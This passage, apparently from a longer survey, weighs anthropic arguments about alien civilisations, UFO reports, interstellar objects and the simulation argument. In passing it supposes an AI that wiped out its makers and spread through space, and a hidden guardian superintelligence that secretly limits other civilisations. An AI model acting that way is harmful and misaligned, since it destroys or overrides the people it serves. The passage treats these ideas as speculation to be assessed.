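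Under these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If the model is right, another civilisation has very probably already built something capable of taking over galaxies, but we should still expect to see no sign of it in the sky.

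The model also implies that quiet civilisations are rare nearby. We could expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if there were more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. More than ten million would be needed for us to expect one to be active here now, even if each lasted a million years. Someone who thinks that humanity has a good chance of spreading through space should therefore not expect to find neighbours in the Galaxy.

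How surprising our date is depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars stay habitable. Many of these planets keep one side permanently facing the star, suffer strong flares or may lose their atmospheres. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate of six steps puts us at up to the eleventh percentile, which is only mildly surprising. They answer that life may develop in many ways, for instance on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter less. The question is still open, and its answer could remove most of the need for a deadline.

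The model was also fitted to its main evidence. Our date was used to set how often grabby civilisations arise, and the empty sky was used to set their speed, so neither counts as a successful prediction. The model can still gain support if our date is very improbable without a deadline. If we would otherwise be among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations, a hypothesis that made our date ordinary could gain support by a factor of up to about 100. It would gain none over the rival hypothesis that only stars like the Sun can support civilisations, which would also make our date ordinary.

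The estimate of speed fails if expansion is hard to see, as it would be with the quiet machines in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. We could then use the grabby model to put a limit on how common such machines are, but we could infer little from it about how fast they move.

What we can infer from our existence also depends on which observers belong in the reference class. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA. They treat us as typical of civilisations that begin in empty space, and leave out everyone born later inside a grabby civilisation. If those people count, Olum's problem returns, and the model makes our position extraordinarily unlikely.

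### Is the filter ahead of us?

SIA leads to a different worry. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied it to the Great Filter, Hanson's barrier to spreading through space.

Imagine two worlds that each contain a billion suitable planets and produce one expanding civilisation. In the first, the filter comes early, so only one planet reaches our stage, and its civilisation goes on to expand. In the second, the filter comes late, so a thousand planets reach our stage, but 999 of their civilisations fail to expand. The sky may look equally empty from both, but the second world has a thousand times as many civilisations like ours. Someone who accepts SIA and starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely should therefore be 99.9 per cent sure that we live in the second, and about 99.8 per cent sure that our civilisation will fail to expand.

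SSA can also lead to pessimism, through the Doomsday Argument. If humanity were to fill the Galaxy, we would be among the very first people ever to live, which SSA makes surprising. According to *sia and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, SIA avoids the original argument but not the version that involves the Great Filter. Grace's thesis, whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), compares three principles, of which at most one can be correct. Two of them always imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, while the results of the third, SSA, vary with the details.

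The forum post *sia wont doom you* objects that every argument about the Great Filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old our Galaxy is. In a very young galaxy, nobody would have had time to expand, so we wouldn't need a filter to explain the silence. This objection makes it harder to say how much of the silence a filter must explain, but SIA still favours worlds with more civilisations at our stage.

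An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space wouldn't be a late filter in Grace's sense, because its expansion would prevent civilisations like ours from arising, just as its makers' expansion would have. SIA gives more weight to worlds in which few civilisations lead to any expansion, whether by people or machines. It therefore counts against the claim that civilisations at our stage commonly produce expanding superintelligences, and makes disasters that leave nothing behind more probable.

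### How many should we see?

SIA doesn't favour unlimited amounts of life. If expanding civilisations were too common, they would have filled the universe before we appeared. Olson uses these opposing effects to estimate how many we should see. He starts from almost complete ignorance about α, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and gives equal prior probability to every order of magnitude, so the prior is proportional to 1/α. With v now written as a fraction of the speed of light, the rest of the calculation has three steps:

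1. The share of space that is still empty today is e^(−αv³s), where s is a number that summarises how many places and how much time expanders have had.
2. Olson assumes that civilisations at our stage are more numerous in proportion to α. SIA therefore multiplies the prior by α × e^(−αv³s). The α cancels the 1/α in the prior and leaves a distribution in which the average rate is 1/(v³s).
3. For a given rate, the expected number of visible expanders that haven't reached us is α(1 − v³)s. Putting in the average rate gives 1/v³ − 1.

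The probability that at least one expansion is visible is 1 − v³, and this result depends on SIA. The formula looks like the one in the static model, but there it gives the share of expansions that are visible and have not yet reached us.

Olson also calculates how the estimate would change if a perfect survey of the whole sky found nothing. The last column of the table, which follows from his formulas, gives the share of the universe we should still expect expanders to occupy today.

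| Speed | Expected number visible | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected share of space already occupied if a perfect survey finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 7 | 88% | 11% |
| 0.9c | 0.37 | 27% | 42% |
| 0.99c | 0.03 | 3% | 49% |

Before any survey, the expected share is one half at every speed. A survey that finds nothing lowers it a lot if expansion is slow but hardly at all if expansion is fast. So someone who accepts SIA and Olson's other assumptions should believe that expanders probably hold part of the universe already, even if nobody ever finds one.

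That is a very strong conclusion to draw from our existence and an empty sky. Olson notes that the results barely depend on the details of cosmology or the width of the prior, which he sees as a possible reason for suspicion. In a well-known thought experiment about SIA, a "presumptuous philosopher" keeps favouring whichever theory implies more observers, even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. Olson calls SIA the weakest link in his own argument.

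*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) extends the model by treating two more quantities as unknown: q, the fraction of civilisations at our stage that lead to cosmic expansion, and v, the greatest practical speed. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and of each value of v by v³, because low values leave more empty space where civilisations like ours can appear. For example, if speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c seem equally likely at first, SIA favours 0.1c by 729 to 1.

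This effect suggests slower expansion, whereas in the grabby model an empty sky suggests that expansion is fast. Olson and Ord show that the two effects can cancel exactly. A perfect survey that found nothing would return v to its original prior, but it wouldn't change the estimate of q. They leave open what fraction of expanding civilisations existing surveys would have detected. The results don't apply to someone who is certain from the start that expansion is impossible or almost never happens. For that person, our existence provides no new information about either quantity.

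Lukas Finnveden made a related calculation in 2019. He assumed that probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and that none has reached our Galaxy. Under SIA, he expected other civilisations to colonise about 95 per cent of the space within our reach before we could get there. He expected them to reach about two-thirds of the rest eventually if we did not.

Finnveden prefers a rule for making decisions over SIA. If civilisations are common, many copies of us face the same choice in a large universe, so the choice matters more. Someone who cares about the total result should therefore act as if civilisations were common, even without believing they are. On that reading, his 95 per cent figure can guide such a person's plans but isn't evidence that aliens exist.

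### What could still tell these hypotheses apart

The most informative discovery would be a large region of altered galaxies with a clear boundary. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) concludes that any visible galaxies of this kind should be at cosmological distances, in groups whose boundaries move at a moderate fraction of the speed of light. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) estimates that the nearest region would typically cover about 1 per cent of the sky, roughly 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. To find one, astronomers would have to examine galaxies about a billion light-years away. The waste-heat surveys described earlier looked for individual galaxies, so they weren't designed to recognise such a boundary.

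A gap in the distribution of galaxies would be much weaker evidence. Turchin rejects an intergalactic void 300 million light-years across as a candidate because it still contains galaxies and ordinary gravity can explain how it formed. If astronomers found a convincing boundary, they could work out the speed of expansion from its shape. Hanson and colleagues suggest that an expanding civilisation's changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed so far. Expansion could then be slower than they estimate, and careful surveys might find long circular arcs where altered regions meet untouched ones.

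Studies of planets around small stars could test the grabby model without finding another civilisation. If such planets nearly always lose their atmospheres, and ocean worlds don't provide another route to advanced life, the date we appeared is less surprising and the argument for a deadline weakens. Signs of life on many of these planets would strengthen the argument, although simple life wouldn't show that civilisations can develop there too.

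Olson and Ord propose testing SIA with spacecraft. Breakthrough Starshot was a project to develop probes that travel at a fifth of the speed of light. If SIA and their model are right, engineers should run into unexpected difficulties that make such speeds close to the practical limit for any civilisation. If much faster craft turn out to be feasible, either SIA or the model is wrong. A project ending for lack of money would not be evidence about the limit.

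None of these observations would reveal a superintelligence that had already arrived and left us alone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* recommends looking for artefacts and faint traces of technology, and cites a proposal by Paul Davies and Robert Wagner to search images of the Moon. Our own existence doesn't stop us from finding such evidence, because quiet machines could be here without preventing anyone from looking for them.

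## Hidden observers and unexplained objects near Earth

If a superintelligence reached the Solar System long ago and left us alone, it may still be here. Some people suppose it is hiding, and others think we have already seen its machines without recognising them. A few versions of each idea make testable predictions.

### The zoo hypothesis

The astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973, suggesting that advanced civilisations treat the Earth like a wildlife reserve and watch it without interfering. In 2024, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch described the choice as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", arguing that the only alternative may be a Galaxy in which technological civilisations have always been very rare or absent.

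Crawford repeats the reasoning in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. If, very optimistically, one technological civilisation arose in the Galaxy every year and lasted 1,000 years, about 1,000 would exist now. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, so our radio searches could easily have missed it. But about ten billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and it would be odd if none had ever taken over the Earth. Either they chose to leave it alone, or there were never that many civilisations.

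If settlers had taken over the Earth, we wouldn't have evolved here, so under the narrow version of SSA an untouched Earth isn't evidence either way. The rest of the Solar System is better evidence, because we could have evolved on Earth even if aliens had covered Mars in mines.

There are also more than two options. Corbet's bored explorers, or machines that spread very thinly, would leave the Earth alone without any agreement to do so. According to Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch highlight the zoo hypothesis despite its faults because they think the other explanations are even worse.

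Its main fault is that every faction within every civilisation has to obey the rules, perhaps for billions of years, since a single group of dissidents could give the secret away. Suppose there are a million such groups, and each independently has a one in a million chance per century of revealing itself to us. The chance that none does so in 500 years is then less than 1 per cent.

Ronald Bracewell suggested a way round this problem, in which the first civilisation to spread could impose its rules on all the others. A superintelligence might be good at this because it could last for billions of years without changing its goals. The hypothesis would then depend on the goals of one system instead of the good behaviour of a million groups. However, the first system to spread would have to want a zoo, and we have no evidence about how likely that is.

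Amri Wandel suggests that aliens take an interest only in technological societies, so they would have needed to hide for just a few hundred or a few thousand years. The shorter period makes the secret easier to keep, but the suggestion doesn't explain why nobody settled here during the billions of years before.

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch also doubt that the zookeepers could conceal their waste heat, their space debris and all the other inhabited planets that the zoo hypothesis implies. To hide all this, the zookeepers might have to fake much of the sky, as in the planetarium hypothesis.

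### Predictions that could fail

The basic zoo hypothesis predicts silence, which is also what we would expect if the Galaxy were empty. Some versions predict that the watchers will eventually make contact, for example once we pass some threshold of technology or maturity. To test this, supporters have to name the threshold in advance and say how soon contact will follow. We have already developed radio, exploded nuclear weapons, walked on the Moon and sent a spacecraft into interstellar space, and no one has contacted us, so anyone who expected prompt contact after one of these was wrong.

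A supporter can always move on to the next threshold, but each one that passes in silence makes the threshold version less probable. Suppose someone gives that version a probability of 10 per cent, spread evenly over those four achievements and a fifth that we haven't reached. Silence after each of the first four reduces the probability to about 2 per cent, all of it assigned to the fifth.

In the late 1990s the Canadian educator Allen Tough set up a website called Invitation to ETI, on the theory that a probe near the Earth might be reading the internet and might answer if invited. Nobody has announced a verified reply. This is evidence against probes that read our websites and are willing to talk, but not against observers who avoid all contact with us, because they would ignore the invitation. A reply would also be hard to trust, because anyone can write to a website and claim to be an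 alien. The best proof of identity might be something astronomers could check, such as the position of an unknown artefact.

Other researchers propose looking for the artefacts without help. A radio search can succeed only if signals are arriving while we listen, whereas an object on the Moon could have been there for billions of years. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu pointed out in 2012 that people had searched so little of the Solar System at high resolution that small probes could easily be here unnoticed. If a probe is equally likely to be in any possible hiding place, and we have thoroughly searched 1 per cent of them, finding nothing reduces the odds that a probe is here by only 1 per cent. Even on the Moon, an object a metre wide would be about two pixels across in the sharpest images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and about four in those from India's Chandrayaan-2 orbiter.

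James Benford suggests starting the search with co-orbital objects, small bodies that share Earth's orbit around the Sun and would make good observation posts. One of them, Kamoʻoalewa, reflects light much as lunar rock does, so it may be a piece of the Moon. China launched the Tianwen-2 spacecraft in May 2025 to collect a sample from it. If Kamoʻoalewa turns out to be rock, that will rule out only one of many possible hiding places.

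*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* describes a search that might work even if hidden observers are careful to avoid detection. Any civilisation that mines asteroids or leaves large structures to decay should produce a lot of debris. Starlight would push specks about a thousandth of a millimetre wide into interstellar space, and some would drift here and settle in the lunar soil. The observers may be unable to stop them. Finding specks of artificial alloy would show that somebody had been building in space, but not that they were watching us. A thorough search that found none would be evidence against a Galaxy crowded with builders, hidden or not. The idea goes back to Alexey Arkhipov in the 1990s, and researchers are still working out how much soil they would need to examine.

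The prediction most directly about superintelligence comes from a commenter on an internet forum. In this scenario, an ancient civilisation built a superintelligent guardian, possibly to prevent extinction. The guardian permanently limits the technology of every civilisation it reaches, including its makers. It doesn't need to show itself, and the commenter predicts that it won't let us develop an unrestricted superintelligence.

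This prediction would fail if somebody built an unrestricted superintelligence and nothing stopped it. Nobody has done so yet, which is also what we would expect without a guardian. If projects keep failing, the cause may be technical difficulty, lack of money or new laws, and the commenter thinks the guardian's interference needn't be visible. Supporters would also have to define "unrestricted" now. Otherwise, they could claim that the guardian had secretly restricted any future superintelligence. The commenter considers the scenario unlikely because the guardian's builders would have had to be skilled enough to make it permanent and still choose a design that crippled their own future.

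### When is it aliens?

To claim a strange speck in the lunar soil as evidence of aliens, its finder would have to rule out causes that nobody has discovered yet. Kipping and Wright work out how confident the finder would need to be.

Say we are certain that no known process could have produced the speck. Either aliens made it, or some undiscovered process did that has nothing to do with aliens. Kipping and Wright include unknown activities of life from Earth in this second category, so a secret human technology would count. Let u be the probability that the undiscovered process is the right explanation. The probability of aliens is then 1 − u, and the odds in favour of aliens are (1 − u)/u. For these odds to be better than 10 to 1, we need

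(1 − u)/u > 10

1 − u > 10u

u < 1/11 ≈ 9.09%

In general, odds better than O to 1 require u to be below 1/(1 + O). Kipping and Wright call this the Alien Hunter's Criterion.

In practice, we can't be certain that known processes are ruled out, because the measurement might be wrong. If the odds that the event really lies outside known processes are R to 1, the odds in favour of aliens are

(1 − u)/(u + 1/R)

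This makes the limit on u stricter.

| Odds that known processes are ruled out | u must be below this for 10 to 1 odds on aliens |
|---|---|
| Certain | 9.09% |
| 100 to 1 | 8.2% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.5% |
| 10 to 1 | Impossible, even if u is zero |

Kipping and Wright treat a low value of u as a sign that we understand a subject almost completely. But u also depends on how likely aliens are. Suppose that, before anyone looked, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that an undiscovered natural process would produce such a speck, and a 1 in a million chance that aliens would. We would understand the subject well, but u would still be 99.9 per cent. It meets the criterion only if aliens are more than ten times as probable as all the undiscovered alternatives together.

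The formula also assumes that the observation itself doesn't help us choose between aliens and an undiscovered process, but some observations would. Kipping and Wright think the best candidate is a radio message containing a lot of information, which no natural process seems likely to produce. A bare tone is less convincing. The "Wow!" signal of 1977 was strong and narrow, but it has never repeated, and we can't tell from the data whether it came from beyond the Solar System.

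### 'Oumuamua

In October 2017 the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii photographed an object about 400 metres long that had come from outside the Solar System. Astronomers named it 'Oumuamua. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb argues that it was an alien artefact, probably a light sail, which is a thin sheet that sunlight pushes along. Cowie (2023), in *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, sets out three puzzles behind this claim:

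- Pan-STARRS found 'Oumuamua after so little searching that either astronomers were very lucky or such objects are far more common than standard models predicted.
- Changes in its brightness suggested that it was shaped like a long cigar or a flat pancake, and either shape would be very unusual for a natural object.
- It moved away from the Sun faster than gravity alone would allow. Comets do this when sunlight turns their ice into jets of gas, but the Spitzer Space Telescope didn't detect the carbon gases it should have seen.

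The extra push on 'Oumuamua weakened with the square of its distance from the Sun, as the pressure of sunlight does. Loeb multiplies the small probabilities that a comet would have the right shape, spin steadily and make no sudden jerks, and concludes that 'Oumuamua would be a one-in-a-trillion comet.

This figure is not the probability that 'Oumuamua was natural. Multiplying is correct only if the oddities are independent, and a steady spin and a smooth path could easily have the same cause. We also need to know how probable the observations would be if 'Oumuamua were a sail, and how probable such a sail was to begin with. A sail has to face the Sun to get the full push, but 'Oumuamua was rotating. The puzzle about numbers applies to sails as well, because finding one so quickly implies that an enormous number are drifting about at random, unless somebody aimed this one at us.

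A team of astronomers replied to Loeb in 2019 that each of the puzzles could have a natural explanation. For example, steam might have pushed 'Oumuamua without being noticed, because the Spitzer telescope couldn't have detected water. But 'Oumuamua would then have had about a tenth as much carbon dioxide as any known comet. Cowie objects that the team showed only that natural explanations were possible, which Loeb had never denied. Cowie thinks the team was right but needed two further arguments.

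One objection concerns the prior probability of the sail hypothesis. Cowie imagines coming home to hear the church music his grandfather used to play. His grandfather's presence would explain the music perfectly, but his grandfather is dead. Similarly, a sail might explain 'Oumuamua's path, but we don't know whether anyone has sent sails here. In 2020 astronomers spotted another object that sunlight was pushing, which turned out to be an old rocket stage. That case shows that sunlight can push a light artificial object in this way, but there we already knew that people launch rockets.

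Loeb quotes Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. Cowie replies that the natural explanations are improbable rather than impossible, and that the alien explanation may be even less probable. Even if a million civilisations had each launched a probe like Voyager 2, we would probably have only a tiny chance of ever meeting one. Cowie concludes that nobody knows the prior probability of Loeb's hypothesis, not that it is low. This shows that Loeb hasn't established his claim, but not that the claim is false.

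Cowie also argues that there may be natural explanations nobody has thought of yet, which philosophers call unconceived alternatives. Engineers know roughly what can make a bridge collapse, but we know much less about small objects from other planetary systems, and 'Oumuamua was the first anyone had seen. Saturn's small moon Pan, for example, turned out to have a bizarre flattened shape that no theory had predicted, and astronomers later worked out how it could have formed.

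Several new explanations for 'Oumuamua have appeared since Loeb made his argument. In 2021 Alan Jackson and Steven Desch proposed that it was a chip of frozen nitrogen from a planet like Pluto. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman suggested that radiation had produced hydrogen inside the object's ice, and that the hydrogen escaped when the Sun warmed the ice. Astronomers have also found small objects in our own Solar System that speed up or slow down without any visible gas. The nitrogen and hydrogen explanations were designed to fit 'Oumuamua, so their fit is not a successful prediction, but they show that the list of natural explanations was incomplete when Loeb wrote. A value of u below 9 per cent would have been hard to justify.

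Cowie admits that Loeb's critics could appeal to unconceived alternatives to dismiss almost any evidence. He defends the appeal because scientists have repeatedly found natural explanations for supposed signs of alien life. Critics should have less room to make it as astronomers learn more. 'Oumuamua is now too far away to examine, but the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should find many more interstellar objects. If some of them are strange in the same way and turn out to be made of ice, Loeb's case will be much weaker.

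### 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers discovered the third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, on 1 July 2025. Later that month, Loeb and two colleagues published a paper asking whether it might be alien technology, though they said it was far more likely to be a comet. This time, astronomers still had months to check which it was.

Loeb pointed out that its path lay within 5 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit, which he gave a chance of 0.2 per cent. He chose this feature after seeing the path, which makes the low figure less impressive. If there are 50 independent features that might have seemed suspicious, each with a chance of 0.2 per cent, an ordinary comet has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one of them.

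The paper also discussed how an alien craft could brake as it passed the Sun, hidden from the Earth, and stay in the Solar System. 3I/ATLAS passed the Sun at the end of October and kept going. Telescopes showed a cloud of gas and dust around it, as expected for a comet. The James Webb Space Telescope found about eight times as much carbon dioxide as water in this cloud, one of the highest ratios ever seen in a comet, but an unusual composition is hardly surprising in a comet from another star. NASA concluded that 3I/ATLAS was a comet, and radio searches found no artificial signals.

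A defender could say that the craft was disguised as a comet or decided not to stop. Either reply would save the claim only by removing the features that made it testable.

### The case for taking sightings seriously

Unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP) is the official American term for what most people call UFOs. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that it is rational to consider alien technology as an explanation for some of them. He calls a hypothesis rational if it contradicts no well-established fact or theory, is not highly improbable for some other reason, and explains otherwise unexplained evidence.

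People often ask why anyone would cross interstellar space to bother military pilots. Lane replies that the question assumes large crewed ships that came here because of humans. A small self-replicating probe is more plausible, and it could have arrived before humans existed.

Whatever a probe's makers wanted, they would have needed to survive and to gather resources, including information. Lane calls this the dual-goals hypothesis. A living planet is full of information that they couldn't get elsewhere, so the probe would have reason to watch it secretly. If a civilisation arose there, the probe would wait until the danger outweighed the value of the information, and then put a stop to it. The argument doesn't depend on biology, because an AI that had wiped out its makers would have the same two goals.

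This avoids the zoo hypothesis's need for every civilisation to obey the same rule, because one civilisation could do all the watching. Lane also considers the "dark forest" hypothesis, in which civilisations stay silent because hidden rivals destroy any they notice. He objects that destroyers who cared only about their own safety should have eliminated life on Earth long ago, whereas the watchers he proposes have a reason to wait.

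Lane gives two reasons why pilots might see observers that are so good at hiding. Every decision-making system takes short cuts and makes mistakes, and spies sometimes show themselves on purpose to test a country's defences. Only a few of the sightings have to be genuine for the argument to hold.

Investigators have found ordinary explanations for perhaps 95 per cent of UAP reports. Lane denies that we can infer anything about the rest from this. Suppose we draw balls from a bin and see 95 per cent of them clearly, all of them white. We can infer that the others are white only if coloured balls are no harder to see. UAP reports have even less in common than the balls, because all that links them is that somebody couldn't identify what they saw.

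Scientists have also been wrong to ignore witnesses. They dismissed sailors' stories of giant rogue waves until instruments on an oil platform recorded one in 1995. Lane cites research finding that witnesses who are confident straight after an event, before anyone has influenced them, are usually accurate.

His main example is from November 2004, near the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. The radar operator on another ship reported that unknown objects moved erratically for several days, and that some dropped from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. Two jets went to investigate. In clear weather, their four crew members saw a smooth white object, 40 to 50 feet long with no wings or visible exhaust, darting about above a patch of churning water. It rose towards one of the jets and vanished. The radar operators soon picked up an object about 60 miles away, at the jets' secret meeting point,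 and another crew filmed something in infrared. Lane argues that it would take an unlikely combination of faults and coincidences to explain all of this. The US Department of Defense still lists the case as unresolved.

### How probable were visitors to begin with?

Lane thinks the prior probability depends mostly on how many civilisations have existed. He cites an estimate of at least 2.8 million in the Galaxy, which is based on the assumption that life and then technology would develop on suitable planets given enough time. Lane gives reasons to think this is likely, but other researchers disagree. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord combined the whole range of published estimates for each factor in the Drake equation. They found a 52 per cent chance that there is no other detectable civilisation in the Galaxy at present, and a 38 per cent chance that there is none in the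 observable universe. These figures also depend on guesses, but they don't support Lane's confidence that the prior is reasonably high.

Crawford rejects the alien explanation of UAP partly because it would imply a Galaxy full of civilisations. This objection doesn't work against Lane, since one civilisation could have sent probes everywhere. Crawford's stronger objection is that nothing about an unidentified object in the sky connects it with aliens in particular, unless we already have an idea of what their machines would do.

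Lane does predict what the watchers would do, which is hide. This makes any given sighting improbable, so he explains the sightings by saying that the watchers sometimes slip up or show themselves on purpose. They may, but we can't independently estimate how often. Lane also says his hypothesis is testable because it implies that astronomers probably won't find alien signals, but that result would be even more likely if the Galaxy were empty.

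Lane's views on AI lead to a riskier prediction. He thinks that superintelligence may be the most threatening technology of all, and that it may appear on Earth within a decade. If he is right, we should expect the watchers to stop us soon. If they do so by wiping us out, nobody here will be able to record that the prediction came true. If people build a superintelligence that could threaten other stars and nobody intervenes, that will be evidence against both Lane's hypothesis and the forum commenter's idea of a guardian.

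Lane also argues that secret military technology becomes a less plausible explanation over time, because secrets come out. In his example, a sighting initially has a 99 per cent chance of being secret technology and a 1 per cent chance of being aliens. The chance that the technology has become public rises steadily, reaching 100 per cent after 30 years. If nothing has come out after 20 years, Lane multiplies 99 per cent by one third to get 33 per cent for secret technology, and assigns the remaining 67 per cent to aliens.

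That is a mistake. Silence after 20 years has a probability of one third if the object was secret technology and 1 if it was aliens, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(aliens | no disclosure) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/3) ≈ 0.03

The probability is 3 per cent rather than 67. The last column of the table shows the result if the starting probabilities also include a 10 per cent chance that the witnesses or instruments were wrong, with secret technology at 89 per cent.

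| Years without disclosure | Aliens, by Lane's method | Aliens, by Bayes' theorem | Aliens, if error is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 34% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 67% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 29 | 97% | 23% | 7% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 9% |

The jump to 100 per cent in the third column comes from assuming that no secret can last more than 30 years. Lane bases this on the Enigma secret of the Second World War, which came out in 1974 and may be the longest-kept modern secret we know of. But we can only know of secrets that have come out, so governments may have kept others for longer.

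### How reliable are the witnesses?

Lane is right that scientists shouldn't dismiss witnesses automatically. But the research he relies on comes largely from criminal cases, where a witness has to recognise a person, not judge the speed of an unfamiliar object in the sky. A small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away, and nobody can work out an object's speed by eye without knowing its size or distance. Fighter pilots know the outlines of other aircraft, which helps them rule out known aircraft.

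Kipping and Wright also argue that to interpret a report, we need to know how often witnesses report strange objects when no aliens are present. We could measure this by testing witnesses under a sky known to be free of aliens, but if aliens may be visiting everywhere, no such sky exists. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers could at least learn how often good witnesses misjudge ordinary objects. They could fly balloons and drones past unsuspecting pilots and compare the pilots' reports with the recorded flight paths.

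The 95 per cent of reports with ordinary explanations also provide some of this information. Lane is right that they don't prove the rest are ordinary, but many came from people who were sure they had seen something extraordinary. Better instruments could help test whether the unexplained cases are mistakes too. They should explain more of the cases if so, but make any that involve alien machines harder to explain away.

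The *Nimitz* case is one of the best because it involved several people and instruments. But Lane picked it from a very large number of reports, a few of which are likely to contain strange combinations of ordinary errors. The most extreme claim, that an object fell 28,000 feet in 0.78 seconds, also depends on unpublished radar data. The object would have had to average about 11 kilometres per second, more than 30 times the speed of sound, and should have produced a violent shock wave and intense heat. The operators checked and restarted the radar, which makes a simple fault less likely, but radar can also register two separate objects as one that has moved very fast.

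Lane reasonably concludes that scientists should be willing to consider alien technology when the evidence in a case justifies it. He also makes the stronger claim that it seems to be the best explanation for the *Nimitz* sighting. By the Alien Hunter's Criterion, 10 to 1 odds in favour of alien technology would require odds of more than 10 to 1 that the object did something no known process could do, and a probability below 9 per cent that an undiscovered natural process or secret human technology was responsible. The witness accounts don't establish either condition. The original radar recordings and the full infrared video, if they still exist, could help establish the first.

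## Whether builders outside a simulated universe could be detected

The simulation hypothesis is that another civilisation is running our universe as a computation. The builders would be outside our universe, so we could not see them with telescopes or reach them with spacecraft. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says they would presumably be superintelligent, since they were able to simulate conscious people. Evidence that we live in a simulation would therefore also be evidence that a superintelligence already exists.

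### Bostrom's argument

The simulation hypothesis is different from the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has enough computing power to run ancestor simulations, which recreate the history of a civilisation like its own, including people's minds. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
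- Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument rests on a formula for the share of people like us who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number each interested civilisation runs. Suppose one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, one in 100 of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. Then f_P × f_I × N_I is 100, and 99 per cent of people like us are simulated. With the same number of simulations, the share falls below 1 per cent only if f_P × f_I is below about 1 in 100 million.

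The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as those that don't. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a fix for this problem in 2011.

Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous because ancestor simulations would use only a tiny share of a posthuman civilisation's computing power. In 2003 he estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run such a simulation in one second with a millionth of its processing power.

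If 99 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no other evidence about which group we belong to, we should be 99 per cent sure that we are simulated. The argument doesn't establish that the share is high, because one of the other two statements could be true instead. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but avoids naming a number, and he thinks many people who find one of the three statements obvious are overconfident.

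### Why Kipping's answer stays below one half

Elon Musk has said that the chance we live in the real world is one in billions. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects that such figures come from comparing the number of simulated worlds with the number of real ones, which assumes that somebody runs simulations.

Kipping combines Bostrom's first two statements into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs simulations with conscious people in them. He gives this the same prior probability, one half, as the hypothesis that somebody does. The only evidence he allows at first is that we are conscious and live in some kind of world. This is certain under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1 and each keeps its probability of one half. If somebody does run simulations, there are N simulated worlds and one real one, so

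P(we are simulated) = 1/2 × N/(N + 1)

The result approaches one half as N grows but never reaches it. This limit comes entirely from the prior. The table applies the same method to other priors. Its last column uses SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers like us, and assumes that every world has the same number of people.

| Simulated worlds, if anybody runs them | Prior of 10% that somebody does | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% | Prior of 50%, with SIA |
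|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| 9 | 9% | 45% | 81% | 82% |
| 999 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99.8% |

Kipping says his result would be similar if he counted people instead of worlds, but this isn't true for someone who accepts SIA. He also suggests that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is much more complicated than its rival. His calculation is a good reply to Musk, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom, who never claimed that the first two statements are false.

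Kipping then takes into account that we haven't created any such simulations ourselves. In his model, simulated civilisations can run simulations of their own, with less computing power at each level, until the power runs out. Most worlds are at the bottom level and can't run any. If each civilisation that runs simulations runs 1,000, about 99.9 per cent of worlds have none, so the fact that ours has none is almost no evidence about whether it is simulated.

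If we started running simulations of people, the hypothesis that nobody does would be false. Nearly every world in the model that runs simulations is itself simulated, so with a million simulated worlds and 1,000 simulations per civilisation, the probability that ours is the real one would drop to 0.1 per cent. We could therefore learn more about whether we are simulated from our future computers than from most physics experiments, provided we could tell whether the people in our simulations were conscious.

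The physicist Sean Carroll has pointed out that in such hierarchies a typical simulated civilisation lives in a world where simulating conscious people is impossible, yet the argument starts from the premise that it is possible. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still build impressive simulations and suspect that better ones were possible. This explains why they might believe the premise, but their own computers would be poor evidence for it.

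### Can we trust what we know about computers?

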